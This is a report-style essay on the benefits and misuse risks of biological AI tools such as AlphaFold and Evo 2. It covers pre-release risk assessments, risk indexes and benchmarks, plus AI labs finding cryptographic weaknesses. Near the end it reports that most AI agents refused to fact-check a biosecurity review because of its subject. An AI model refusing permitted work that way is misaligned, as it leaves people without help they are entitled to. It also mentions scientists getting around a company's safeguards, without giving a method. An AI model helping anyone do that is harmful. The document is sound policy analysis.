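Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Among junior scientists who became project leaders, the expected time to do so was 7.33 years for those who used AI and 8.70 years for those who didn't. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but ambitious or well-funded scientists may still be more likely to take up AI. Junior scientists who used AI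 were also 13.64% more likely to become project leaders, but the statistical support for that figure is weak because, even in the four disciplines with the clearest differences, the test used a far looser threshold than usual.

Teams that used AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. They averaged 1.99 junior scientists, against 2.89 in other teams, and 3.58 established scientists, against 4.01. If AI is the reason, there are fewer places for junior scientists, although those who find one do well. The loss of places could become a delayed harm, because today's junior scientists are the people who would later have the experience to notice when a model is wrong.

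AlphaFold seems to have helped institutions with fewer resources. In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found that it benefited researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of publications in top journals. This makes sense for a tool that replaces costly equipment and comes with a free database. The same may not be true of models that need a lot of computing power or that a company keeps to itself, as Isomorphic Labs appears to do with its drug-design engine.

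It is too early to say much about who will profit from new medicines, because the commercial gains from research that uses AlphaFold have hardly begun. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early-stage drug development is targeting the proteins that AlphaFold opened up to basic research, though they think it may in the future.

Safety measures can make access less equal. Divakaruni and colleagues' findings suggest that under-resourced laboratories may gain most from an open model, but these overlap with the laboratories that GovAI places in the gray zone. A well-funded university could easily meet a requirement for a biosafety certificate because it already has safety staff, while a small laboratory might have to give up the model unless a funder paid for the training.

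### Discoveries that weaken existing protections

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transactions, private messages and software updates secure. In December 2026, it provided the clearest case of AI research weakening a protection that people already depended on. On 2 December, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". That day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications, urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption.

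A day later the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had gone further in private. According to a summary of that report, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The evidence for the request and its exact terms therefore comes from press reports.

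In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. According to the statement, the newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause and defended the research by arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

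The researchers were testing what their models could do before releasing them, and the weaknesses they found had always existed. The discovery is dangerous even though the researchers intended no harm, because someone else could find the same weaknesses or steal the findings before the world has changed its encryption. Safeguards on a hosted model reduce that danger only while no equally capable model is available with open weights.

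Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. She also argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest that *Fortune* disclosed alongside the article.

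The timing may favour her view. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that the world is already replacing its older encryption, so this is a good time to have a powerful new way of testing the replacements. Green added that this holds only if AI does not undermine all the hard mathematical problems on which encryption could rest.

The main counterargument is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make its own progress. Research meant to warn defenders could then become the attackers' fastest way to break the old encryption. Suppose defenders need three years to replace that encryption. If a rival working alone would need ten years to find the same weaknesses, theft is the main danger, and there is a strong case for limiting the work to a few people. If the rival would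 need only one year, defenders need as much warning as possible, and a pause would mostly hurt them. Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, partly because the companies are withholding their methods and timelines.

The disagreement over a "pause" is narrower than it sounds. Goldwasser favours closer coordination with security agencies, and the reported request would have let a small team continue. The two sides disagree mainly about how many people should be involved. Anthropic had just handled a separate result more openly, which was easier to justify because that result was less urgent and the attack was still theoretical. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government, then published it for others to examine, noting that it had no practical consequences for today's systems.

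Fortunately, replacement encryption already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to it in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had intended. US government agencies have until 2035 to complete the change, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. But new encryption cannot protect data that others have already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can, so a message sent in 2026 could be exposed years after its sender switches to safer encryption.

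## What does the record show so far?

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, so the public has had a powerful biological AI tool for more than five years. Economists can now measure some of the benefits, although the best-known figure conflates two separate findings. Nobody has publicly documented a case of someone using a biological design model to hurt people. That is good news, but five years is a short time to look for rare events, and most of the evidence suggesting that the risk has been low comes from elsewhere.

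### AlphaFold's measured benefits

Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues reported in *AlphaFold* (2025) that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries had used the AlphaFold database, including more than 1 million people in low- and middle-income countries. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* gives a later count of over 3.4 million. These figures measure reach, so someone who looked up one protein may be counted the same as someone who relies on the predictions every day.

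Individual projects show more clearly how useful the predictions are. Griffin and colleagues describe a University of Oxford team that used AlphaFold to help work out the full structure of a malaria protein, then showed where antibodies that block transmission attach to it. The protein is a promising vaccine candidate against malaria, which kills about 610,000 people a year.

The best-known estimate of the overall effect comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group. Its study, *AI in Science* (2025), by David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson, shares its main title with the economics paper mentioned earlier. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental protein structures at a rate 45–49% higher. Hassabis and colleagues summarised this as an increase of over 40% in researchers' submissions of "novel experimental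 protein structures", but the figure covers all the structures, novel or not. The study measured novelty separately and found that structures linked to AlphaFold 2 also tended to be less like known ones, though laboratories determined them in less fine detail.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could not control which researchers used AlphaFold, so they used citations to work out who had been exposed to it. They traced the work that cited three core AlphaFold 2 papers, directly or through other papers. They did the same for other recent advances in the field, with and without AI, and compared all of these groups with ordinary structural biology. To make the comparison fairer, they matched researchers with similar earlier records and checked that their careers had been developing in similar ways. Submissions increased more for AlphaFold 2 than for the other advances.

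This design has several weaknesses, most of which the study acknowledges. Citing AlphaFold isn't the same as using it. Researchers who adopted it may have had more money or ambition than those who didn't, and matching on past careers does not fully remove that difference. Google DeepMind also supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

The more serious difficulty is that Hill and Stein found almost no change in the total rate at which laboratories determine structures. If a third of structural biologists adopted AlphaFold and each then submitted 45% more structures, while everyone else carried on as before, the total would rise by 15%, which should be noticeable. Unless the total would otherwise have fallen, part of the 45% probably reflects which biologists adopted AlphaFold rather than AlphaFold's effect on their work. Hill and Stein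 cite research by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it.

There is stronger evidence that AlphaFold changed how laboratories work and what they study. Determining one structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more. Researchers can save effort by starting from a similar structure, but unfamiliar proteins often had none. According to the NBER summary of Hill and Stein's work, the use of such starting points rose by 21 percentage points among proteins with no similar solved structure. By the end of the period, more than half of the structures solved for these proteins relied on AlphaFold's predictions. Sun and colleagues, who tracked 245,396 experimental structures, also found that researchers' attention moved towards more novel proteins. These results fit the increase in basic research on previously unsolved proteins that Hill and Stein measured.

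The medical benefits are less certain. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers building on AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but the researchers and laboratories that built on it saw no clear increase in clinical citations. Hassabis and colleagues say that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research focuses on understanding disease. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, who counted papers with a disease among their official subject headings, found 9.4% for papers that cite AlphaFold 2 directly and 14.8% for those linked to it indirectly, against about 24% for structural biology in general. The 30% figure may include everything published in medical fields. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". New drugs usually take more than five years to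 develop, so we would expect roughly these results even if the eventual benefits turn out to be very large.

### Evo 2's first year

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, a genome model with open weights, in February 2025. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the developers' review of the model's first year, reports more than 88,000 downloads from the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 100,000 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. By then, other papers had cited the work over 200 times.

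Outside researchers have already used Evo 2 in several fields. One group scored variants of a gene involved in Alzheimer's disease and found that the scores reflected how much each variant may contribute to a person's risk. Another tested the model on mutations in farm animals, where it could help breeders avoid passing on harmful ones. An open model can also quickly lead to new models, as when a third group condensed Evo 2 into a much smaller one for studying how DNA folds inside cells, cutting the time and memory needed for that work by a factor of 500.

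The most striking result was a set of working viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Of the 285 designs the team tested, 16 produced viruses that multiplied and inhibited the target bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. The developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, and reported that the model performed poorly on human viruses as a result.

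Nearly all of this is early research, and the summary comes from the model's developer. It shows that a specialised open model can gain many users within a year, but not yet that any patient is better off.

### The public record of misuse

In May 2024, Griffin and colleagues wrote that they had seen no credible evidence that anyone had designed, or even tried to design, harmful pathogens or toxins with a specialised biological design model. They cited a 2023 report by Moulange and colleagues that had also found no public record of such models causing harm.

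More recent public statements do not contradict them. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) gave AI misuse as one reason for greater vigilance but called it "potential". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress dated 16 November, discusses concerns about misuse but reports no case in which it led to harm. The biological cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September disclosure mentioned earlier, involved working scientists who had got around the company's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic did not assert that these scientists intended harm.

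The 2024 statement still appears to hold, at least as worded, because Anthropic's disclosure concerned a general-purpose LLM. But it is less reassuring than it was in 2024, because LLMs can now operate the specialised models it was about. Someone looking for AI's contribution to an attack would have to examine both kinds of model.

The public record is also incomplete. Misuse of open weights is hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that relevant data are often classified, especially when they concern governments' own use of AI. A failed attempt to cause harm could easily stay secret, and the origin of a large outbreak might too, although the outbreak itself could not.

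### What the tools could do in 2025, and what has changed

A clean record is unsurprising if the tools were not capable of much, and it is only weak evidence about more capable ones. In 2025, a National Academies committee assessed existing tools on three tasks. It concluded that they could design toxins, but that any resulting threat would probably be local, well short of an epidemic. For the second task, making an existing pathogen more harmful, the tools could model only a few specific features, because the data were scarce and the biology was complicated. No available tool could do the third task, designing a new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could be used to train one to do so.

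Within a year, the viruses designed with the Evo models had made that last finding partly out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the work as the first genome-scale design by generative AI. The genome was small, with 11 genes, and the model had received extra training on thousands of related viruses. Designing a virus that could cause a human epidemic would be much harder, and the committee was mainly concerned with viruses of that kind. Even so, people who had expected AI tools to remain unable to design a virus were proved wrong within months.

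The second finding has held up better. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, biological foundation models (large models that users can adapt to many tasks) still perform poorly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The experts consulted saw a period of refinement, without fundamental shifts. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some models can already generate designs for pathogens more harmful than natural ones. Laws and treaties restrict the testing of harmful designs, so outsiders have little evidence on how often such designs would work.

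Assessments of the risk from LLMs have changed since late 2024. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded from the available studies that neither the LLMs nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk, though it criticised many of those studies as speculative or poorly documented. During 2025, several leading developers added safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. By 2026, Anthropic had stated in a risk report that its models may significantly help relevant threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

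Direct tests of how much a model might help somebody have given mixed results. Early uplift studies mostly found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent study found that an LLM without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for weapons-related tasks. Active Site, a research organisation, has since run a trial in a real laboratory. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called the evidence on biological risk "limited and contested", which still seems fair.

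### What five event-free years can rule out

Suppose a serious event has the same chance, *p*, of happening each year. The chance of five years without one is then (1 − *p*)⁵. At the usual 95% confidence level, five event-free years rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)⁵ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45, so the record rules out only annual chances above about 45%.

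| Annual chance of an event | Chance of five event-free years | Event-free years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 45% | 5% | 5 |

A clean record is some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who in 2021 thought that annual chances of 1% and 10% were equally likely should, after five years without an event, put about 62% on the lower figure. That is a modest shift from 50%, and they would still have good reason to worry about the higher figure.

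The calculation also makes two generous assumptions. It treats all five years alike, but the tools have improved and spread. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Evo 2 has been available for less than two years, and two event-free years rule out only annual chances above about 78%. The calculation also assumes that someone would recognise and report any event. If only half of all events were reported, the true annual chance could be as high as 90% even after five years without a reported event.

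Counting users instead of years makes the safety record look stronger than it is. If none of 3.4 million AlphaFold users has caused harm, the chance that any one user does so is below about one in 1.1 million, at 95% confidence. That limit still allows for as many as three harmful cases among the next 3.4 million users. The calculation also treats a student looking up a protein as a test of what a determined attacker could do, which it isn't.

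### Evidence that narrows the range

An annual chance anywhere near 45% is hard to believe, mainly because so few people attempt biological attacks. Griffin and colleagues describe the deliberate development and use of biological weapons as extremely rare since 1975, when the international treaty banning them came into force. If ten groups made a serious attempt every year, which would be a great many by historical standards, each would need about a 6% chance of success to produce a 45% annual chance that at least one succeeded. A successful attack would also count as harm from a model's release only if the model had contributed to it.

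The record is longer for the worst outcome, a deliberately started pandemic. Nobody is known to have started one in the 51 years since the treaty took effect, so the same calculation rules out annual chances above about 6%. Most of those years came before the AI tools, so this limit applies to the background risk, which the tools may since have increased.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Something other than safeguards must therefore explain most of the clean record. It could be that few people want to misuse these tools, that those who do lack the skill or materials, or that the tools don't yet help them much. Griffin and colleagues note that some biosecurity practitioners make a similar point about information, since a great deal about toxins and pathogens has long been available online without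 an increase in attacks.

The capability findings are useful because they don't require waiting for a harmful event. If a tool cannot do something, nobody can use it for that purpose. The physical work is a further obstacle. Even with expert designers and a small, well-studied virus, 269 of the 285 designs in the Evo 2 work failed. But a skilled team can test hundreds of designs, so a low success rate is a much weaker barrier for experts than for novices.

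These barriers may not last. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center think the most immediate danger is that LLMs and open tools will make up for missing expertise, and that the gravest in the longer term is AI-assisted pathogen design. The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes between more people becoming able to do harm and experts becoming able to do worse harm, and describes both as future possibilities. If either prediction comes true, the low rate of past attacks will be a poor guide to future risk.

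Reports of attempted attacks would be more useful than another few years without an attack, since attempts are presumably more common than successes. But Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable it found, so they can't be used to estimate the total number of attempts, and developers can't monitor how people use open-weight tools in the same way.

The annual chance of a serious, recognisable attack that depended on these tools has therefore probably been well below 10% so far. Nobody can yet tell whether it has been 1% or 0.01%. If such an attack killed as many people as COVID-19, which caused an estimated 27 million excess deaths, a 1% annual chance would mean an average of 270,000 deaths a year, and a 0.01% chance would mean 2,700.

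## How is a model's potential for misuse assessed before release?

A clean safety record for older models is weak evidence about a more capable new one, so developers have to judge a release mainly by what the model can do and what people could already do without it. Few publish their assessments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, covered 1,196 models released since September 2024 in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) and found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of them, or about 30. The most capable general-purpose LLMs made up 60% of that group, which leaves about a dozen assessments for more than 1,100 specialised models. Some developers may have assessed risks without publishing the results, but most of these models come from universities, where a small research group may have nobody to do an assessment.

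### Google DeepMind's assessment of AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, Griffin and colleagues published one of the fuller public accounts of a pre-release misuse assessment, for AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind opened the AlphaFold Server that month but had not yet given outside researchers the model's weights.

The company began by researching, partly with outside partners, where AI tools for biology were heading, how people might use them, and how that could help or harm biosecurity. It had first looked into these questions in 2020, when few people were discussing them.

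The next step was an "Ethics and Safety Assessment", in which a team in charge of responsible development worked with AlphaFold's scientists and outside experts to identify possible risks and benefits and judge how likely and how important each was.

Google DeepMind also consulted more than 50 experts in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. That figure covers the whole development of AlphaFold, so it presumably includes the 30 or more specialists the company consulted before releasing AlphaFold 2. Fewer experts may have considered AlphaFold 3 itself.

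The company then compared AlphaFold 3 with existing AI tools and with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures, including some from viruses and other pathogens. A model that predicts a structure already in the archive gives nobody anything new.

Google DeepMind's internal Responsibility & Safety Council reviewed the assessment and gave feedback on the release. The company concluded that it could release AlphaFold 3 safely because the model "does not lead to a material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available state-of-the-art structure predictors. This is a claim about marginal risk. Griffin and colleagues describe no trial that measured what people could do with and without the model.

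The process's strengths were that it drew on several fields, examined what the model could actually do, and had people outside the AlphaFold team review the result. But the public has only a seven-page summary. Although it shows that Google DeepMind took the question seriously, outsiders can't check the conclusion because the summary contains no estimates of likelihood, no record of where the experts disagreed and no definition of "material". The final reviewers also worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

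Google DeepMind expected AlphaFold 3 to do valuable things that earlier tools could not, such as predicting how proteins interact with DNA and RNA, yet concluded that the model added no material risk compared with other tools. These claims are in some tension, but both could be true. A better prediction may save a drug company months of work, while a lack of laboratory skill still stops most people who want to cause harm. In that case, the model is safe partly because of barriers outside it, which may not last.

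Griffin and colleagues also argued that AlphaFold was not a protein design model and so needed a different approach to biosecurity. Within months, BindCraft turned the older AlphaFold 2 into a design tool, which suggests that a model's intended purpose is a poor guide to how people will later use it.

### Judging each model against the last one

The tools Google DeepMind used for comparison presumably included AlphaFold 2, which it had released itself. If a developer always compares a new model with the best one already available, each release raises the baseline for the next.

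In the earlier hypothetical case, ten releases each raise the risk by 5%. A developer that treated only increases above 20% as material would approve all ten if it compared each release with the one before. If it instead measured from a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before the first release, it would stop at the fourth, which would bring the total increase to about 22%.

The usual reply is that withholding the tenth model would not undo the release of the first nine. Anyone who wanted to misuse the tenth could do almost as much with the ninth, while legitimate researchers would lose a better tool. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* similarly argued in 2024 that studies should measure a model's risk against the tools people already have. This reasoning is largely right for a single release decision, because a developer controls only its own model.

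The argument that comparable models already exist is weaker if those models are not equivalent. Two structure predictors might perform equally well on ordinary proteins but differ in the few cases that matter for misuse. A rival model available only on a web server is also a poor substitute for downloadable weights. The argument does not support releasing the first model of its kind, and AlphaFold 2 was much closer to being the first of its kind in 2021 than AlphaFold 3 was three years later.

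The reply can also become circular. If three developers build similar models and each releases its own because the other two are about to, each may be right that its release adds little risk, even though together they could have withheld all three.

Withholding a model gives others some time to prepare, even when an equivalent is certain to arrive. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether LLMs refuse hazardous biology requests, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. Four months might be enough for makers of synthetic DNA to update their screening, but not to develop a vaccine and get it approved. The value of the delay depends on whether somebody has a plan for using it.

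Comparing a model with available tools helps a developer decide whether to release it, but can't show how much the overall risk has risen. That requires tracking the cumulative increase in risk from a fixed date. Governments have more reason than developers to do this because they can respond with measures that cover every model, such as rules on synthesis screening.

Assessing models one at a time can also miss what they can do together. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that an AI agent combined with a biological AI tool may have abilities that assessors don't see when they test either one alone. Griffin and colleagues listed this as future work in 2024, writing that the field needed to move from evaluating single biotechnologies to "suites" of them.

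### Starting from the most dangerous capabilities

Assessors can first decide which abilities would be most dangerous, then test whether a model has them. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommended this approach in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (*PLOS Computational Biology*, 2025). They started with a short list of the types of laboratory research that scientists and US policymakers had already singled out for special oversight, and matched each with AI capabilities that raise the same concern.

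Many biosafety rules rely on lists of named pathogens. These lists still help control who may hold an organism, but Pannu and colleagues think they are a poor basis for testing AI. A model that has learned a general skill may be able to apply it to an unlisted organism, and a list can make people less watchful for new dangers. Testing for capabilities instead also spares assessors from guessing an attacker's plan. Pannu and colleagues cite an earlier National Academies panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology.

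Pannu and colleagues would prioritize capabilities that could lead to a pandemic in people, or to something similar in animals, plants or the environment. Toxins and germs that don't spread can still hurt many people, but the damage is self-limiting. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that biosafety specialists traditionally pay more attention to common, less serious accidents.

A simple calculation supports their priority. If an event that would kill 10 million people has a 0.01% chance of happening each year, it causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. Ten laboratory accidents a year that each kill one person cause ten deaths. But the 0.01% is a guess, whereas people can count accidents.

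The next step is to turn each capability into a test that suits the model. A genome model can't answer written questions as an LLM can, so it needs a computational task. The developers of Evo 2, for example, adapted ProteinGym, an existing benchmark of how well models predict the effects of mutations. Pannu and colleagues also want developers to set thresholds before they see the results and to commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses one (an if-then commitment). A developer that sets its threshold afterwards may be tempted to choose one that its model hasn't crossed.

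The hardest part is confirming that a worrying result is real. The only sure way to find out whether a dangerous design works is to make it, which could cause an accident. Researchers therefore look for harmless stand-ins that test the same ability, but someone must then judge whether success with a harmless protein would carry over to a harmful one.

When Pannu and colleagues wrote, only one of the example capabilities on their list had been fully achieved and scientifically validated. They knew of no published, independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures, and no study testing how combining different kinds of AI tool changes the risk. RAND's June 2026 tests of LLM agents were a start on studying combinations, but they included only two biological tools.

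This approach can cope better with an unexpected plan than with an unexpected capability. If someone finds a new way to misuse a capability on the list, the assessors have at least tested for it, but they will miss any dangerous capability that nobody thought to include. Pannu and colleagues call their examples illustrative and not exhaustive, but a developer with limited time will probably test only what is on the list.

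### The Global Risk Index

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, published a Global Risk Index for biological AI tools. They assessed many tools with the same method, which makes the results easier to compare than assessments by individual developers. Because these tools were already available, the index can inform release decisions only for later tools.

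For *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools, apparently in the same survey that produced the count of 1,107 in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment, scored each on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, and combined the results into one rating. A highly capable tool that only its developer can run should therefore be a lower priority than an equally capable one that anyone can download.

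RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 called for no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the red group makes up 23% of the highest-performing tools, and 61.5% of the group is fully open source, which works out to eight of the 13.

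The 13 red tools are 23% of the 57 that the researchers scored, but the researchers picked those 57 because they were advanced, so this does not mean that 23% of all biological AI tools are dangerous. The red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 that the survey found, although some of the unscored tools might also have been rated red.

The second percentage partly reflects the scoring method, which counts availability and so makes open tools more likely to be rated red. Openness is also common in this field. Epoch AI found that 58% of the models in its database have publicly available code for running them, though its definition of openness may differ from the index's. The more important finding is that at least eight tools in the highest category can no longer be withdrawn.

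Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the public version of the index doesn't identify the tools it scored. This is probably because a ranking of the tools most open to misuse would help people who want to misuse them. Epoch AI withholds its detailed data on safeguards from the public version of its database and considers requests for access from people with a legitimate interest.

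Secrecy prevents outside scientists from challenging a tool's colour rating, and universities from looking it up when deciding whether to host the tool. The scores also rest partly on judgement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which sorts capabilities into tiers by similar criteria, describes its tiers as an aid to coordination, not as a validated scoring system. The index is probably best treated the same way, as a guide to which tools need closer testing.

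RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive", and most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is now building the Risk Index Observatory, which will look for new tools and update its assessments continuously. A language model will first screen tools using their technical descriptions, and experts will then review those that seem most important. RAND plans to publish summaries and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

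The observatory will also include a calculator for developers, who will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans and receive a rating and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. This could be the most useful part for a small university group that cannot consult 50 experts, and unlike the index, it could influence a release before it happens. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate. Because developers supply the information, the rating can be only as accurate as their understanding of their own models.

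### How many tools have safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the index's results alongside the 3% figure for safeguards mentioned earlier, but the two come from different surveys. The 3% figure comes from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Epoch AI, 2025), in which Villalobos and Atanasov reported that "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models had safeguards. They defined safeguards broadly, to include filtering the training data, evaluating risks, refusing some requests and controlling access. They also noted that the most capable models, such as AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

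Epoch AI's larger survey of newer models found safeguards in 3.2% of them, nearly the same share. Most of the models with safeguards were leading LLMs. Of the leading LLMs, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other biological models.

Many of these models would be of little use to anyone planning harm, so a low figure isn't alarming in itself. For example, a program that predicts whether a small molecule will make a good drug may not need safeguards. The share of the 13 red tools that have safeguards would be more informative, but neither survey reports it. Epoch AI also did not test how well the safeguards work, and it warns that some are easy to remove.

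### From test scores to real risk

Developers of LLMs assess them far more often, and they rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that a computer can usually mark. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeat, and their scores are easy to compare, but it is hard to tell from a score how likely somebody is to get hurt.

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers on how a model's potential for misuse is assessed before release. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) says his review is mostly about what these evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. SecureBio, which builds such benchmarks and works with leading developers, shares his concern. Its *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how benchmark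 performance translates into changes in real-world risk.

One reason for the gap is that a benchmark measures only part of what an attack would require. Suppose an attack has several steps, and a model raises the chance of completing one of them from 40% to 80%. If the chance of completing all the others is 1%, the overall chance of success rises from 0.4% to 0.8%. With two attempts per decade, the annual chance of a successful attack rises from 0.08% to 0.16%. If the model also led ten times as many people to try, the annual chance would be about 1.6%. In this example, the extra attempts multiply the risk by ten, while the improvement the benchmark detects only doubles it, and no test of the model's knowledge can show how many people will try. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* made the related argument that researchers should study the whole chain of steps.

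Another reason is that the tests become too easy for new models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies and found that models had rapidly reached the top of every publicly described benchmark in use. Even benchmarks designed to measure practical laboratory skill left out many of the complications of real work. Once every new model scores close to 100%, a benchmark cannot show whether the latest is much more dangerous than the one before.

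In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) looked at individual tasks instead of total scores. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, as happens when every model answers them correctly, but that a set of harder tasks still was. Recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world risk. This is more worrying than the flat total scores suggest, although the link between those tasks and real harm is still a theory.

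Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a model fails a fair test of basic knowledge after skilled people have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't help much with anything more demanding. A high score doesn't show whether a person could use the model's knowledge in a laboratory, so uplift trials with people are more informative, though slow and expensive.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts capability test results into estimates of risk. It estimates how many deaths to expect each year from epidemics started by individuals acting alone. Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, each with a low, middle and high value. GovAI acknowledges that the method needs better underlying evidence. The main advantage is that the assumptions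 are explicit, whereas a benchmark score alone leaves readers to supply their own. A critic can therefore dispute the expected number of attempts without rejecting the rest of the estimate.

The problem is more basic for specialised models because there are so few tests. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's larger survey reported any evaluation related to risk, and 68% of those were LLMs.

Safeguards can also hinder assessment. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he checked the paper himself.

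### Delayed harms that the assessments miss

All of these methods depend heavily on what a model can do when it is assessed. Google DeepMind studied where AI tools for biology might be heading, but it based its conclusion about AlphaFold 3 on the tools available in May 2024. LLM agents have since begun to supply some of the expertise that users needed then, and the published conclusion does not indicate how much this would raise the risk.

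Assessments also tend to overlook the models later built from a released one. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were adapted from earlier ones, including 58 from ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, and seven from AlphaFold 2. ESM-2's developers could not have tested the later models in advance, but they could have estimated how much easier its release would make it to build a riskier model. None of the published methods described here produces such an estimate. This matters most for widely used base models, because underestimating the risk of one could affect dozens of later tools.

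The published assessments also concentrate on misuse. Griffin and colleagues included accidents in their definition of biosecurity, and Pannu and colleagues mention them throughout, but neither method estimates how many additional people will attempt hazardous work after a release or how well trained they will be. The assessments also omit possible harms to science itself, such as thousands of researchers building on the same wrong prediction or many laboratories discarding the same useful proteins. A developer could examine both before release, for instance by publishing how often its model gives wrong predictions with high confidence for the least-studied kinds of protein.

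The methods are also specific to biology. Companies testing unreleased models found weaknesses in widely used encryption, so testing before release can reveal a danger in another field. But neither the capability list nor the Global Risk Index would have led anyone to look for weaknesses in encryption.

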